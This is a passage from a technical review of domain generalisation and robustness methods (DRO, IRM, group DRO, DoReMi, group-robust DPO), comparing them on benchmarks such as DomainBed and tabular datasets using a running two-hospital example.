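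In *Enhancing Distributional Stability among Sub-populations*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that DRO ensures performance only within its set of distributions because it considers only a single worst distribution. They instead measure how much P(Y | X) in any sufficiently large subpopulation can differ from P(Y | X) in the whole dataset. Training then favours features for which this difference is small, a softer version of invariance. Extending this approach to new environments requires a further assumption about how they relate to the training data, so choosing between it and DRO still means choosing between assumptions.

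### The solutions side by side

The table gives the excess loss of each method's solution for the two hospitals. It assumes equal noise, with a variance of 1 in the rows where the variance matters. The causal row uses the lenient test of invariance because the strict one rejects every model.

| Method | Model | At A | At B | Average over patients of A and B | At C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | (1, 0.76) | 0.058 | 0.314 | 0.134 | 3.10 |
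| Decorrelation (DWR, SRDO) | (1, 0.76) | 0.058 | 0.314 | 0.134 | 3.10 |
| Chi-squared ball on patients, ρ = 0.25 | (1, 0.74) | 0.068 | 0.292 | 0.135 | 3.03 |
| Wasserstein ball on inputs, δ = 0.2 | (0.83, 0.63) | 0.168 | 0.214 | 0.182 | 2.68 |
| Group DRO | (1, 0.6) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| V-REx with a large penalty | (1, 0.6) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| Causal (lenient test) and IRM | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.04 | 0.712 | 1 |

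Group DRO and V-REx give the same model here only because the noise is equal at A and B. If A's noise variance were 0.8 higher, group DRO would give A's own model, (1, 1), but V-REx would give (1, 1.1), which is worse than (1, 1) for both hospitals.

The choice between group DRO and IRM depends on where the model will be used. On a mixture of A and B, IRM's (1, 0) beats group DRO's (1, 0.6) only if more than 87.5% of the patients come from B. At a new hospital with the same first coefficient, (1, 0) is better whenever the second coefficient is below 0.3. Group DRO protects against changes in the mix of hospitals already seen, but raises average loss by 0.026. IRM gives up far more accuracy at A in order to do better at a new hospital where X₂ matters little or has the opposite effect.

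## Do these methods beat ordinary training on real data?

These methods usually don't beat ordinary training in average accuracy on the standard benchmarks. When researchers tune ordinary training on pooled data as carefully as the alternatives, methods such as IRM and group DRO do about as well or slightly worse, and studies from 2025 and 2026 support this. Most exceptions are tests in which a known spurious relation weakens or reverses, or tests that score a model on its worst group. Researchers now disagree about whether these tests or the standard benchmarks better resemble practice.

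### DomainBed

Before 2020, researchers tested their methods on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), compared nine methods under the same conditions on DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets, including coloured digits, PACS (the same kinds of objects in four visual styles) and photographs of wild animals. They hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. For each method, they chose from 20 random settings. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

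The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for five of the methods, under three rules for choosing the settings.

| Method | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen on a held-out training environment | Settings chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
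| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

CORAL and MMD train a network to produce features with similar distributions in every environment. Under each rule, no method beat pooled training by more than one point. IRM and group DRO trailed pooled training mainly because of one dataset, DomainNet, where they scored 35.7% and 33.7% in the first column against its 41.2%. On the other six datasets, their averages were within half a point of pooled training.

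Pooled training also beat the best published results on four datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning. So at least some of the gains that earlier papers reported probably came from comparing new methods with weak baselines.

DomainBed has little concept shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that in every dataset except the coloured digits, the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. Under pure covariate shift, IRM's condition adds nothing to pooled training if the model is flexible enough, so we should expect roughly a tie. DomainBed's first release also included no stable-learning method.

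Later work has mostly confirmed DomainBed's main result. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) still uses figures from the benchmark's 2021 version as baselines. On PACS, they are 85.5% for pooled training, 84.4% for group DRO and 83.5% for IRM. Papers continue to report gains from new methods, including the causal method in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). But pooled training has improved too. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes a 2025 report from ERM++'s developers that this more thoroughly tuned version of pooled training beat all recent methods on DomainBed.

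The same paper says that researchers have seen similar results on WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of naturally occurring shifts in several types of data. Work on models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and sound, is at an earlier stage. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the DomainBed result as its reason for running a standardised comparison in this area too.

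### Choosing settings without data from the target

Almost every method in this field has a setting that controls how much it protects against a change of environment. In ordinary machine learning, we would choose this setting using held-out data that resemble the test data. No such data exist here, and the rule used to choose the setting can determine which method performs best.

The first rule in the table uses held-out cases from the training environments. It assumes that the test environment is similar to them, which tends to favour the least protective setting. At hospitals A and B, for example, the pooled model has a much lower average excess loss than the invariant one. Tuning a penalty on held-out patients from A and B would therefore turn it off, even if the model was meant for hospital C. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes the same problem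 with real networks. Versions of a network that scored well on the validation data often did badly on the test data, which the paper attributes to spurious correlations shared by the training and validation data.

In DomainBed, choosing models by their accuracy on a held-out training environment worked worse than using data held out from each training environment. The average accuracy of pooled training fell from 67.0% to 63.8%, and about 2.5 points of that drop came from the coloured digits. Holding out a whole environment imitates the move to a new one, but when there are only a few, the one held out may differ from the rest in a way that the test environment doesn't.

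The third rule uses labelled data from the test environment, which a user wouldn't have. It raised IRM's accuracy on the coloured digits from 51.8% to 70.2%, and that of pooled training from 52.0% to 58.5%. IRM's small lead in the last column depends on this dataset. On the other six, IRM averaged about 69% and pooled training about 71%. So IRM can remove a spurious feature whose correlation with the label reverses, but only if the user has a way to choose the right setting. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that the third rule favours methods with more settings, since they can fit the test data more closely.

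Studies of worst-group accuracy have a similar problem. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), choosing settings by average accuracy can give much worse results than choosing them by worst-group accuracy. But choosing by worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which some methods are said not to need.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete until its developers say how to choose its settings. One proposal is to choose the settings that best satisfy the method's assumption. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) chose models by how well their features satisfied certain conditional independences expected of causal features, and this worked better than choosing by validation accuracy.

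TCRI also had the best worst-environment accuracy of the methods compared, although its average accuracy was only competitive. A benchmark that ranks methods by average accuracy would miss this advantage. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two models. The first has 30% error in every environment, while the second has no error in half the environments and 50% error in the rest. Pooled training picks the second model because its average error is 25%, and a ranking by average accuracy would also put it first.

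### Tabular data

Hospitals, lenders and governments mostly hold their data in tables, with one row per person. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) introduced a benchmark for such data because researchers had paid little attention to distribution shift in tables. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues used eight of its datasets in *When Shift Happens* (2025) to compare two kinds of pooled training (boosted trees and an ordinary neural network) with three robust methods.

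| Method | Accuracy in familiar environments | Accuracy in new environments |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, pooled | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, pooled | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 59.7% | 63.1% |

These figures are averages over five random choices of settings, without tuning, which puts methods that depend heavily on a penalty, such as IRM and V-REx, at a disadvantage. But tuning is also difficult in practice, for the reasons above. Conference slides from 2026 by Reddy and colleagues give somewhat different figures but rank the methods in the same order. The neural network scored 80.9% in new environments, group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%.

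WhyShift, another tabular benchmark, was designed to find out what kind of shift each dataset contains. Its developers measured relative regret, which compares the imported model with the best model of the same type for the target:

relative regret = (error of the imported model at the target) / (lowest achievable error at the target) − 1

If an imported model is wrong for 20% of people and the best local model for 16%, the relative regret is 25%. A value near zero means that P(Y | X) hardly changed in any way that matters for prediction, even if the mix of people did. With squared error and noise of variance 1, a similar ratio for the pooled hospital model is 0.06 at A, 0.31 at B and 3.10 at C.

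Liu and Cui report that relative regret was small in the widely used tabular datasets, so most of their shift was covariate shift. Relative regret varied a lot across WhyShift's own seven settings, which include predicting income, insurance and accidents, and some of these had strong concept shift. On tabular data, distributionally robust methods did not beat basic methods such as logistic regression or tree-based ones such as random forests. This result counts against the robust methods in particular, because a lack of concept shift can't explain it.

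### Do causal features generalise better?

The tests so far compare training algorithms. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the causal argument more directly by changing which inputs the models could use. They took 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of them from TableShift. For each task they sorted the inputs into groups, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner:

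- causal: almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue
- arguably causal: all of the causal inputs, plus those that plausibly affect the outcome or may both affect it and be affected by it
- anti-causal: almost certainly a result of the outcome.

One task was to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with environments defined by race. The causal inputs were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise counted as arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change all three. High blood pressure and heart disease counted as anti-causal, since diabetes makes them more likely.

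Nastl and Hardt then trained many kinds of model on each group of inputs and on all the inputs together. They tuned each method with 50 trials and chose settings using data from the training environments. They trained 42,000 models for the main results.

Models that used all the inputs had the best accuracy in both familiar and new environments on all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Models that used the arguably causal inputs came second, and those that used the causal inputs came last, partly because they had so few inputs. For length of stay in intensive care, the data had 7,491 inputs, of which 1,445 were arguably causal and only five were causal. On seven tasks, the models with causal inputs did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone.

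Nastl and Hardt also tested whether causal models lose less accuracy when the environment changes, even if they are less accurate everywhere. The causal models had a smaller drop than the models with all the inputs on only one task, hospital mortality, where they predicted the most common outcome. On seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less for the models with all the inputs. For models with the arguably causal inputs, the drop was about the same as with all the inputs on 15 of the 16 tasks.

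Five tasks had anti-causal inputs, which should be the riskiest kind. Models that used only these inputs were no better than a constant prediction in familiar environments and sometimes did extremely badly in new ones. But adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments on all five tasks.

On the eight tasks with enough training environments for algorithms such as IRM and V-REx, none of these algorithms did better than standard models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction, which tends to return an empty set of causes, returned a non-empty set on only one of six tasks. A different causal discovery algorithm identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

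Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in sorting the inputs could explain the results. They removed inputs from the causal sets and added inputs to the arguably causal sets, one at a time, and also tried 500 random subsets of inputs for each task. Almost none of these sets beat using all the inputs. The exception was in a task about predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved performance in new environments. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so this exception doesn't support using only causal inputs.

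They suggest that the environments may be reweighted versions of one another. If the weights depend only on the inputs, this is covariate shift, and the best predictor in one environment is the best in all of them. It then makes sense to use every available input to get as close to that predictor as possible.

### Was the comparison fair to the causal view?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the supposedly causal inputs were unstable. They looked at the three datasets with the largest gaps between models using only the causal inputs and models using all the inputs. Using Nastl and Hardt's own measurements, they found that the relation to the outcome often changed most for causal inputs, such as birthplace and race for predicting income, and age for predicting public health coverage. It hardly changed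 for many of the non-causal inputs. Either Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some inputs, or unmeasured confounders were affecting the relations.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation with one causal input x and several non-causal inputs r:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

The models were trained with s = 1. The model with all the inputs performed best when s was still 1 in the test data, but the causal model performed best when s changed to −1. A move from hospital A to hospital C is the same kind of change. Nastl and Hardt's simulations also showed that causal inputs do best only after a strong shift.

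This objection explains the result well, but it doesn't give developers much reason to prefer causal inputs. Experts chose these inputs after reading the research, and developers would probably choose theirs in a similar way. IRM and V-REx, which don't depend on a list of causes, did no better. An input can also be a real cause and still have an unstable effect. Nastl and Hardt cite research showing that smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

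Reddy and colleagues argue that environments often differ in a hidden confounder, a variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome. In their simulation, the outcome Y rises with the input X within every environment, but the confounder makes a line fitted to the pooled data slope downwards. Pooled training, IRM, V-REx and group DRO all learned the downward slope. A model that also received summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and spread, recovered the upward slope. On this view, a model should learn how the relation varies between environments as well as what stays the same.

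It would also explain why non-causal inputs help, because they can serve as proxies for the hidden variable. The accuracy of boosted trees in new environments was 69.9% with causal inputs, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all inputs. The gain from using all inputs instead of the arguably causal ones is small, though, and the neural network did slightly worse with all inputs (73.3%) than with the arguably causal ones (73.8%).

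Reddy and colleagues infer hidden confounding because the inputs, the outcomes and the relations between them all shift in these datasets. Hidden confounding could explain these shifts, but so could a population that changes at the same time as the mechanism that produces the outcome. For instance, US states differ in their residents and in their rules for who can get food stamps.

### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

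On many benchmarks, the models that are most accurate in familiar environments are also the most accurate in new ones. Researchers call this "accuracy on the line". The pattern is surprising if spurious features are a serious problem, because relying on them should raise a model's accuracy in familiar environments and lower it in new ones.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) blame the benchmarks, arguing that the spurious correlations in these datasets don't change in ways that would harm a model relying on them. If spurious features still help in the test data, avoiding them won't improve a method's score. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a condition for an informative benchmark: the spurious correlations either reverse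 in the test environment or become much weaker relative to the noise.

Suppose we test the pooled model (1, 0.76) and the invariant model (1, 0) at a new hospital with coefficients (1, b). Their excess losses are (b − 0.76)² and b², so the pooled model does better when b is above 0.38. If b were between 0.5 and 1 at every test hospital, the pooled model would always do better, and we would learn nothing about how the models perform at a hospital like C.

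This pattern breaks down in the chest X-ray experiments described earlier. As the researchers concentrated the pneumonia cases at one training hospital, the network's score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. They created this imbalance on purpose, but an imbalance between hospitals is plausible in practice. Liu and Cui report that accuracy on the line also fails in WhyShift when concept shift is strong.

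Even where the overall pattern holds on average, it can fail on parts of a test set. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding those parts. It found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models with higher accuracy in familiar environments had lower accuracy. A search like this will find some exceptions by chance, but the examples within a subset also had something recognisable in common, which suggests that chance was not the only cause.

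This criticism makes a tie on DomainBed weaker evidence against robust methods, but gives no evidence that they work better than ordinary training. If we accept only benchmarks on which spurious features do harm, we nearly guarantee that methods that avoid those features will look good. We would still need to know how often deployed models encounter harmful shifts. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says only that "some critical situations" call for more robustness.

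The methods also have faults that a better benchmark wouldn't fix. Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, found that many algorithms made their features invariant across the training environments but not in unseen ones. In other cases, the features became more invariant everywhere but less useful for prediction in the unseen environments.

### Where a method has helped

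These methods succeed most clearly at improving subgroup accuracy. For example, Sagawa and colleagues greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing groups by using group DRO with labelled groups and early stopping.

In biology, DRIG reduced the largest errors in predicting gene activity when experimenters altered genes they had not altered in the training data. In medicine, Liu and Cui describe a 2024 study that used sample weights in survival analysis to find biomarkers that stay reliable across patient groups. In another study, on deaths in intensive care, researchers first identified which inputs had shifted most. Rebalancing the groups in the training data then worked better than fine-tuning the model on a small amount of target data.

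Nastl and Hardt cite earlier research suggesting that causal methods are useful for predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital, and for predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. They also mention promising results on photographs of wild animals and on a version of PACS with added spurious correlations.

In most of these cases, the developers had specific information about the shift: labels for the groups at risk, records of experimental interventions, or knowledge that a particular recording system had changed. The shifts were also large, and several studies scored the methods on the hardest cases rather than on the average. Some test sets, including DRIG's, were designed to be difficult. So these results are good evidence that a method can help when its assumption fits the data, but they provide little evidence about how often that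 happens.

### Diagnosing the data first

Liu and Cui argue that researchers have spent too much effort on algorithms and too little on finding out how their data vary. They propose studying this variation at every stage, from collecting data to fixing a deployed model, and call the approach heterogeneity-aware machine learning.

Before training, a developer would look for groups in the data whose inputs relate differently to the outcome. One study applied the predictive heterogeneity score to crop yields, using weather and location as inputs. The algorithm split the data into two groups that closely matched the areas where farmers mainly grow wheat and those where they mainly grow rice, although the data didn't include crop type. A developer could then add the crop as an input or train a separate model for each group.

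For testing, they recommend data with the kind of shift that the method is supposed to handle. A dataset with only covariate shift, for example, is a poor test of IRM. They also describe measuring a model's fragility by finding the smallest change to the data distribution that would worsen its performance by a chosen amount.

When a deployed model does badly, one way to find out why is to compare outcomes for the same inputs in the old and new environments, using only input values that occur in both. Any difference in those outcomes is concept shift, and the rest of the drop in performance comes from the change in inputs. Reweighting the training data may be enough if the change in inputs caused the drop, but the developer probably needs new outcomes or additional inputs if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

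For the pooled hospital model, the average loss is 2.96 higher at C than at A and B. All of that increase is concept shift, so reweighting wouldn't help. In the Boston and Dresden study, comparing the learned relations led to a simpler explanation, apparently the way Dresden staff recorded oxygen for patients who were not on a ventilator. A developer who knows this can recode those entries or add an input for ventilation, which is likely to be safer than relying on a penalty to detect the problem.

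The main limitation is that separating the two kinds of shift requires outcomes from the target environment, so a rural clinic with no data can't do it before it starts using a model. Looking for groups in the training data is still possible, but the next environment may differ in a way that none of those groups do. Liu and Cui also acknowledge that most demonstrations so far are small or specific to one field, and that researchers have no common framework for describing heterogeneity.

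## Do large pretrained models still need these methods?

Developers often start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large and varied dataset, and adapt it to their task. On image tasks, this has improved accuracy in new environments much more than IRM or group DRO has. But pretraining doesn't resolve concept shift, and developers still use some robust methods on top of pretrained models.

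### Why more environments may not be enough

Broad training data help because fewer environments are new to the model. A model trained on X-rays from a thousand hospitals has probably seen most types of scanner and mixes of patients. If hospitals differ only in their inputs, one flexible model can learn the correct relation for all of them.

Under concept shift, adding a training environment only changes the compromise a single model makes. Suppose we add hospital C to A and B in the training data and weight all three equally. The best second coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.07. The excess loss at C falls from 2.56 to 1.14, but at A it rises from 0.16 to 0.87. The average excess loss over the training hospitals rises from 0.16 with two hospitals to 0.68 with three. In this example, the average excess loss of the best single model equals the variance of the second coefficient across hospitals.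 Data from more hospitals give a better estimate of that variance but don't reduce it.

In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) use the term "phantom population" for a compromise that fits none of the actual groups. They add that recovering each group's true relation requires information that distinguishes the groups.

### How much does pretraining help?

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Choi and colleagues compared pretraining against robust objectives on one image network, ResNet18. They trained it either from scratch or from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In five datasets, they created shifts by choosing which images to include. Three other datasets had natural shifts: wild animals at new camera sites, satellite images from new times and regions, and tumour slides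 from different hospitals. The table gives average accuracy under shift.

| Training method | Created shifts, from scratch | Created shifts, pretrained | Natural shifts, from scratch | Natural shifts, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |
| Automatic data augmentation | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |

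Pretraining raised accuracy by 19 points on the created shifts and 8 on the natural ones. Group DRO gained at most 2.8 points, with the pretrained network under natural shifts, and given the reported uncertainties this could be chance. Augmentation added almost 9 points in that same setting. IRM lowered accuracy in all four columns.

Part of the gain from pretraining probably comes from better performance in every environment rather than a smaller drop between environments. For the created shifts, Jeon and colleagues also chose settings using data that resembled the training set, which tends to favour the setting that protects least against a shift. Even so, a developer who can make only one change to such a network should choose pretraining.

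Without any training on the tasks, general-purpose models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, averaged 82.3% on the created shifts but 32.2% on the natural ones. GPT-4o scored about 58% on the tumour slides, where guessing gives 50%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

Group DRO is still useful for protecting a known group when the model is pretrained. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, group DRO with early stopping beat ordinary fine-tuning by almost 12 points on the worst group.

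The benefit of pretraining also depends on how much target data is available. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) covers networks that approximate physics simulations. Pretraining reduced the error in predicted lift by 29% with 1,000 training cases from a new set of shapes, but by less than 2% with all 36,412 cases.

### Retraining only the last layer

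A neural network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers compute. A pretrained network may already have a good feature for the bird and another for the background, and fail only because its last layer gives the background too much weight. Deep feature reweighting therefore freezes the features and retrains the last layer on equal numbers of cases from each group. *Corner Cases* (2025) tests this method on objects of unusual size and position.

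In the coloured digits, for example, if we sample equal numbers of each combination of label and colour, colour matches the label only half the time, but the digit still matches it 75% of the time. Colour therefore doesn't help the new last layer predict the label.

Retraining one layer takes far fewer labelled cases than training a whole network. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 training images, so a balanced sample contains 224, which may be enough for one layer. The method can't help if the frozen features don't include the stable one, and someone still has to identify the groups. For hospitals A and B, balancing gives (1, 0.6), the same model as group DRO with equal noise, so it does no better at C.

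Developers can also apply group DRO to frozen features. With the usual losses, the problem is then convex, so the robust solution is again the ordinary solution for some weighting of the groups. Group DRO often failed on whole networks because they could fit every training case perfectly, which a single layer is less able to do.

Fine-tuning the whole network can undo some of the benefit of pretraining, because the fine-tuning data come from only a few environments. One remedy is to average the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a model pretrained on A, B and C has coefficients (1, 0.07), and fine-tuning on A moves them to (1, 1). Moving a fifth of the way back gives (1, 0.81), which raises the excess loss at A by only 0.03 and lowers the loss at C by 0.71. In a neural network, averaging the weights isn't the same as averaging the predictions, so the tradeoff may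 be less favourable.

### Choosing the data for a language model

Developers of language models also have to decide how much text to take from each source, such as web pages, code and encyclopedias. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used group DRO to make this choice.

1. Train a small reference model on the original mixture.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO. At each step, increase the weight of the domains where its loss exceeds the reference model's loss by the most.
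3. Average the domain weights over the whole run and discard the second model.
4. Train the large model on text sampled in these proportions.

The second model minimises

maximum over domains i of [L(f, i) − L(reference model, i)]

Subtracting the reference loss keeps the method from concentrating on text that is simply hard to predict, a problem that ordinary group DRO has with noisy environments.

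Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture of training data for a model with 8 billion. On the Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains, this raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61%. The large model's average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 points higher than that of a model trained on the original mixture, and it matched that model's accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. It also predicted text better in all 22 domains, including those whose share had fallen. Choosing the mixture took 8% as much computation as training the large model.

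At 1 billion parameters, the robust model itself was worse than an ordinarily trained model in every domain. The mixture it produced still helped, but it favoured a different source of web text from the smaller model's mixture, so the method doesn't identify one correct mixture.

The objective also works only if the model can improve on the reference in every domain. For hospitals A and B, suppose the reference is the pooled model, (1, 0.76). Any change to the second coefficient makes the model worse than the reference at one hospital, so the best solution is the reference itself, with the original weights of 70% and 30%. DoReMi can improve a language model whose training was poorly divided between domains, but it can't help when any gain in one domain requires a loss in another.

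Later tests were less favourable to DoReMi. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with sampling all sources equally, using models of 160 million parameters and six combinations of text sources. DoReMi did better on three of the six combinations, but on another it raised average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 41.6 to 48.5. This is probably partly because DoReMi adjusts each source's weight using only that source's loss, and so doesn't account for how much training on one source helps another. However, the comparison used average performance, which DoReMi's objective doesn't minimise.

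*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) reports that DoReMi failed to produce competitive data mixtures for English, multilingual text or code in models of 8 billion parameters, often because it put most of the weight on one source. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) found that DoReMi's weights oscillated during training and that DoReMi needed over 87 times as much computation as the paper's own method.

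In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) obtained small gains with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, rose from 25.3% to 25.8% after training on 6 billion tokens (pieces of text) and from 25.5% to 26.0% after 30 billion. Guessing gives 25%, so these scores are hardly informative. The model predicted text better overall, but with 6 billion tokens it did worse on code, Wikipedia and a question-and-answer site. So the improvement that Xie and colleagues found in every domain doesn't always occur.

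The data-mixing method for Olmo 3, a family of open language models, optimizes average rather than worst-case performance. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) train many small models on different mixtures, fit a regression that predicts performance from the mixture, and choose the mixture with the best predicted average over 52 tasks. A version that reuses earlier mixtures when the sources change improved results by 11.6% over sampling each source in proportion to its size. But the average can improve while performance on some tasks gets worse.

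### Protecting minority preferences

After pretraining, developers often train a language model on human preferences. People compare two responses to a prompt, and the model learns to favour the one they chose. A common method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which minimises the average of

−log σ(βh)

Here h measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, β is a scaling constant, and σ converts the result into a probability.

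Suppose 70% of people prefer response R and 30% prefer response S, and the model has no information about which group a user belongs to. DPO's average loss is lowest when the model gives R a 70% probability of being preferred. The loss is then 0.36 for the majority and 1.20 for the minority. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found a similar imbalance in two language models. During DPO training, the margin in favour of the preferred response grew for majority preferences but stayed negative and got worse for minority preferences.

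Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average with the loss of the worst-off group:

maximum over groups g of (average DPO loss in group g)

The algorithm gives more weight to groups with larger accumulated losses, much as group DRO does. Ramesh and colleagues also add the user's group to the prompt. Without that information, a model trained on the worst-case objective in the example would give R and S equal probability, and both groups would have a loss of 0.69. If the prompt identifies the group, the model can favour R for one group and S for the other, and both losses can be close to zero.

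Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on global opinion data using the robust objective, which improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced the gaps between groups. They acknowledge that the objective can be too conservative and lower average performance. With enough data and capacity, a model could fit every labelled group using ordinary DPO, so the robust objective should matter most when some groups have little data or are hard to learn.

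Group DRO doesn't protect against changes within a group. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) adds ambiguity sets for changes in the prompts a group sends and in the preferences its members express. Each set has its own radius, and when both radii are zero the method reduces to group DRO. The paper's bound on the error in the model's parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data from that group.

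Some training methods underweight certain groups even without explicit group weights. Group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method, divides each response's reward by the spread of rewards. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) calculates that when responses are graded pass or fail, a group with a 10% or 90% pass rate gets a training signal 60% as strong as a group with a 50% pass rate. To correct this, the paper compares each response with the past rewards of its own preference group.

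### Adapting to the new environment at the time of use

When the prompt includes the group, the model is no longer one fixed predictor. Its weights stay the same, but its predictions depend on information about the environment. Yao and colleagues write this as f(x; θ(c)), where the context c determines the parameters θ. The context might be a description of the hospital, or a few of its past patients with their outcomes.

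We can calculate what such examples are worth at a new hospital. Suppose a model has learned from many hospitals that the first coefficient is 1 and that the second is normally distributed around 0.6 with variance 0.16. The noise has variance 1. The model's prior knowledge then counts for as much as 1/0.16 = 6.25 patients, and it combines this knowledge with n patients from the new hospital. If the average square of X₂ among these patients is 1, the expected excess loss is:

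| Patients with known outcomes | Excess loss at A | Excess loss at C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Four patients from C are enough for the adaptive model to match the invariant model's excess loss of 1 there. At A, the adaptive model is better from the start. Real models have many uncertain coefficients, so they would need more patients.

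The result also depends on which coefficient values the model allows. If it had excluded any second coefficient below 0.2, its excess loss at C would never fall below 1.44, however many patients were in its data. The guarantees in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) similarly require new tasks to lie within the range that pretraining covered.

In practice, adaptation sometimes works well outside that range. Tabular foundation models take labelled rows from a new table as context and predict the labels of the remaining rows without changing the model's weights. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, trained such a model only on images of handwritten digits, laid out as a table, and it predicted Californian house prices well. Another, trained on a single table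 about colleges, nearly matched a random forest on two large benchmarks. The number of different prediction tasks during training mattered most. Models trained on five tasks did little better than chance, but those trained on tens of thousands did well.

Shaheen and colleagues argue that the models learn a general procedure of finding similar rows in the context and combining their outcomes. This would explain how training on digits can help with houses. However, the benchmarks supply labelled rows from the same table as the test rows, so they don't test a move to an environment without labels. If the explanation is right, a model given examples from hospital A will probably make predictions suited to A, even for a patient at C.

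An adaptive model therefore needs current information from the right environment, and often outcomes too. Unlabelled inputs can help when they reveal which environment they came from, but they can't do so at A, B and C, where the inputs have the same distribution. A written description could sometimes help. For example, a note that Dresden staff record 21% oxygen for patients who aren't on a ventilator could let a model interpret those readings correctly.

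Adaptation also makes testing harder. Developers can test a fixed predictor once before a hospital uses it, but an adaptive model's predictions can change whenever its examples change. Wrongly recorded outcomes can also make those predictions worse. A rural clinic with no records would still need a fixed predictor on its first day, and could begin adapting it as outcomes arrive.

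## Which models do competing providers choose?

So far, we have assumed that one developer chooses the model every hospital will use. In practice, several firms may offer models, and each hospital can adopt whichever suits it best. To win customers, a firm has to beat its rivals in at least one hospital, which is a different aim from performing acceptably in all of them.

Xu and colleagues analyse this kind of competition in the Heterogeneous Data Game, the linear model that the two-hospital example comes from. Their motivating case is several makers of diagnostic tools competing for hospitals with different patients. They find that the firms may all offer the pooled model, specialise in different hospitals, or never settle on fixed models, depending mainly on how hospitals choose between firms and how many firms there are.

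### The rules of the game

The game has N providers, each of which offers one model, and K environments, which the paper calls data sources. Three things describe environment k:

- its weight w_k, meaning its share of total demand
- its best coefficients θ_k
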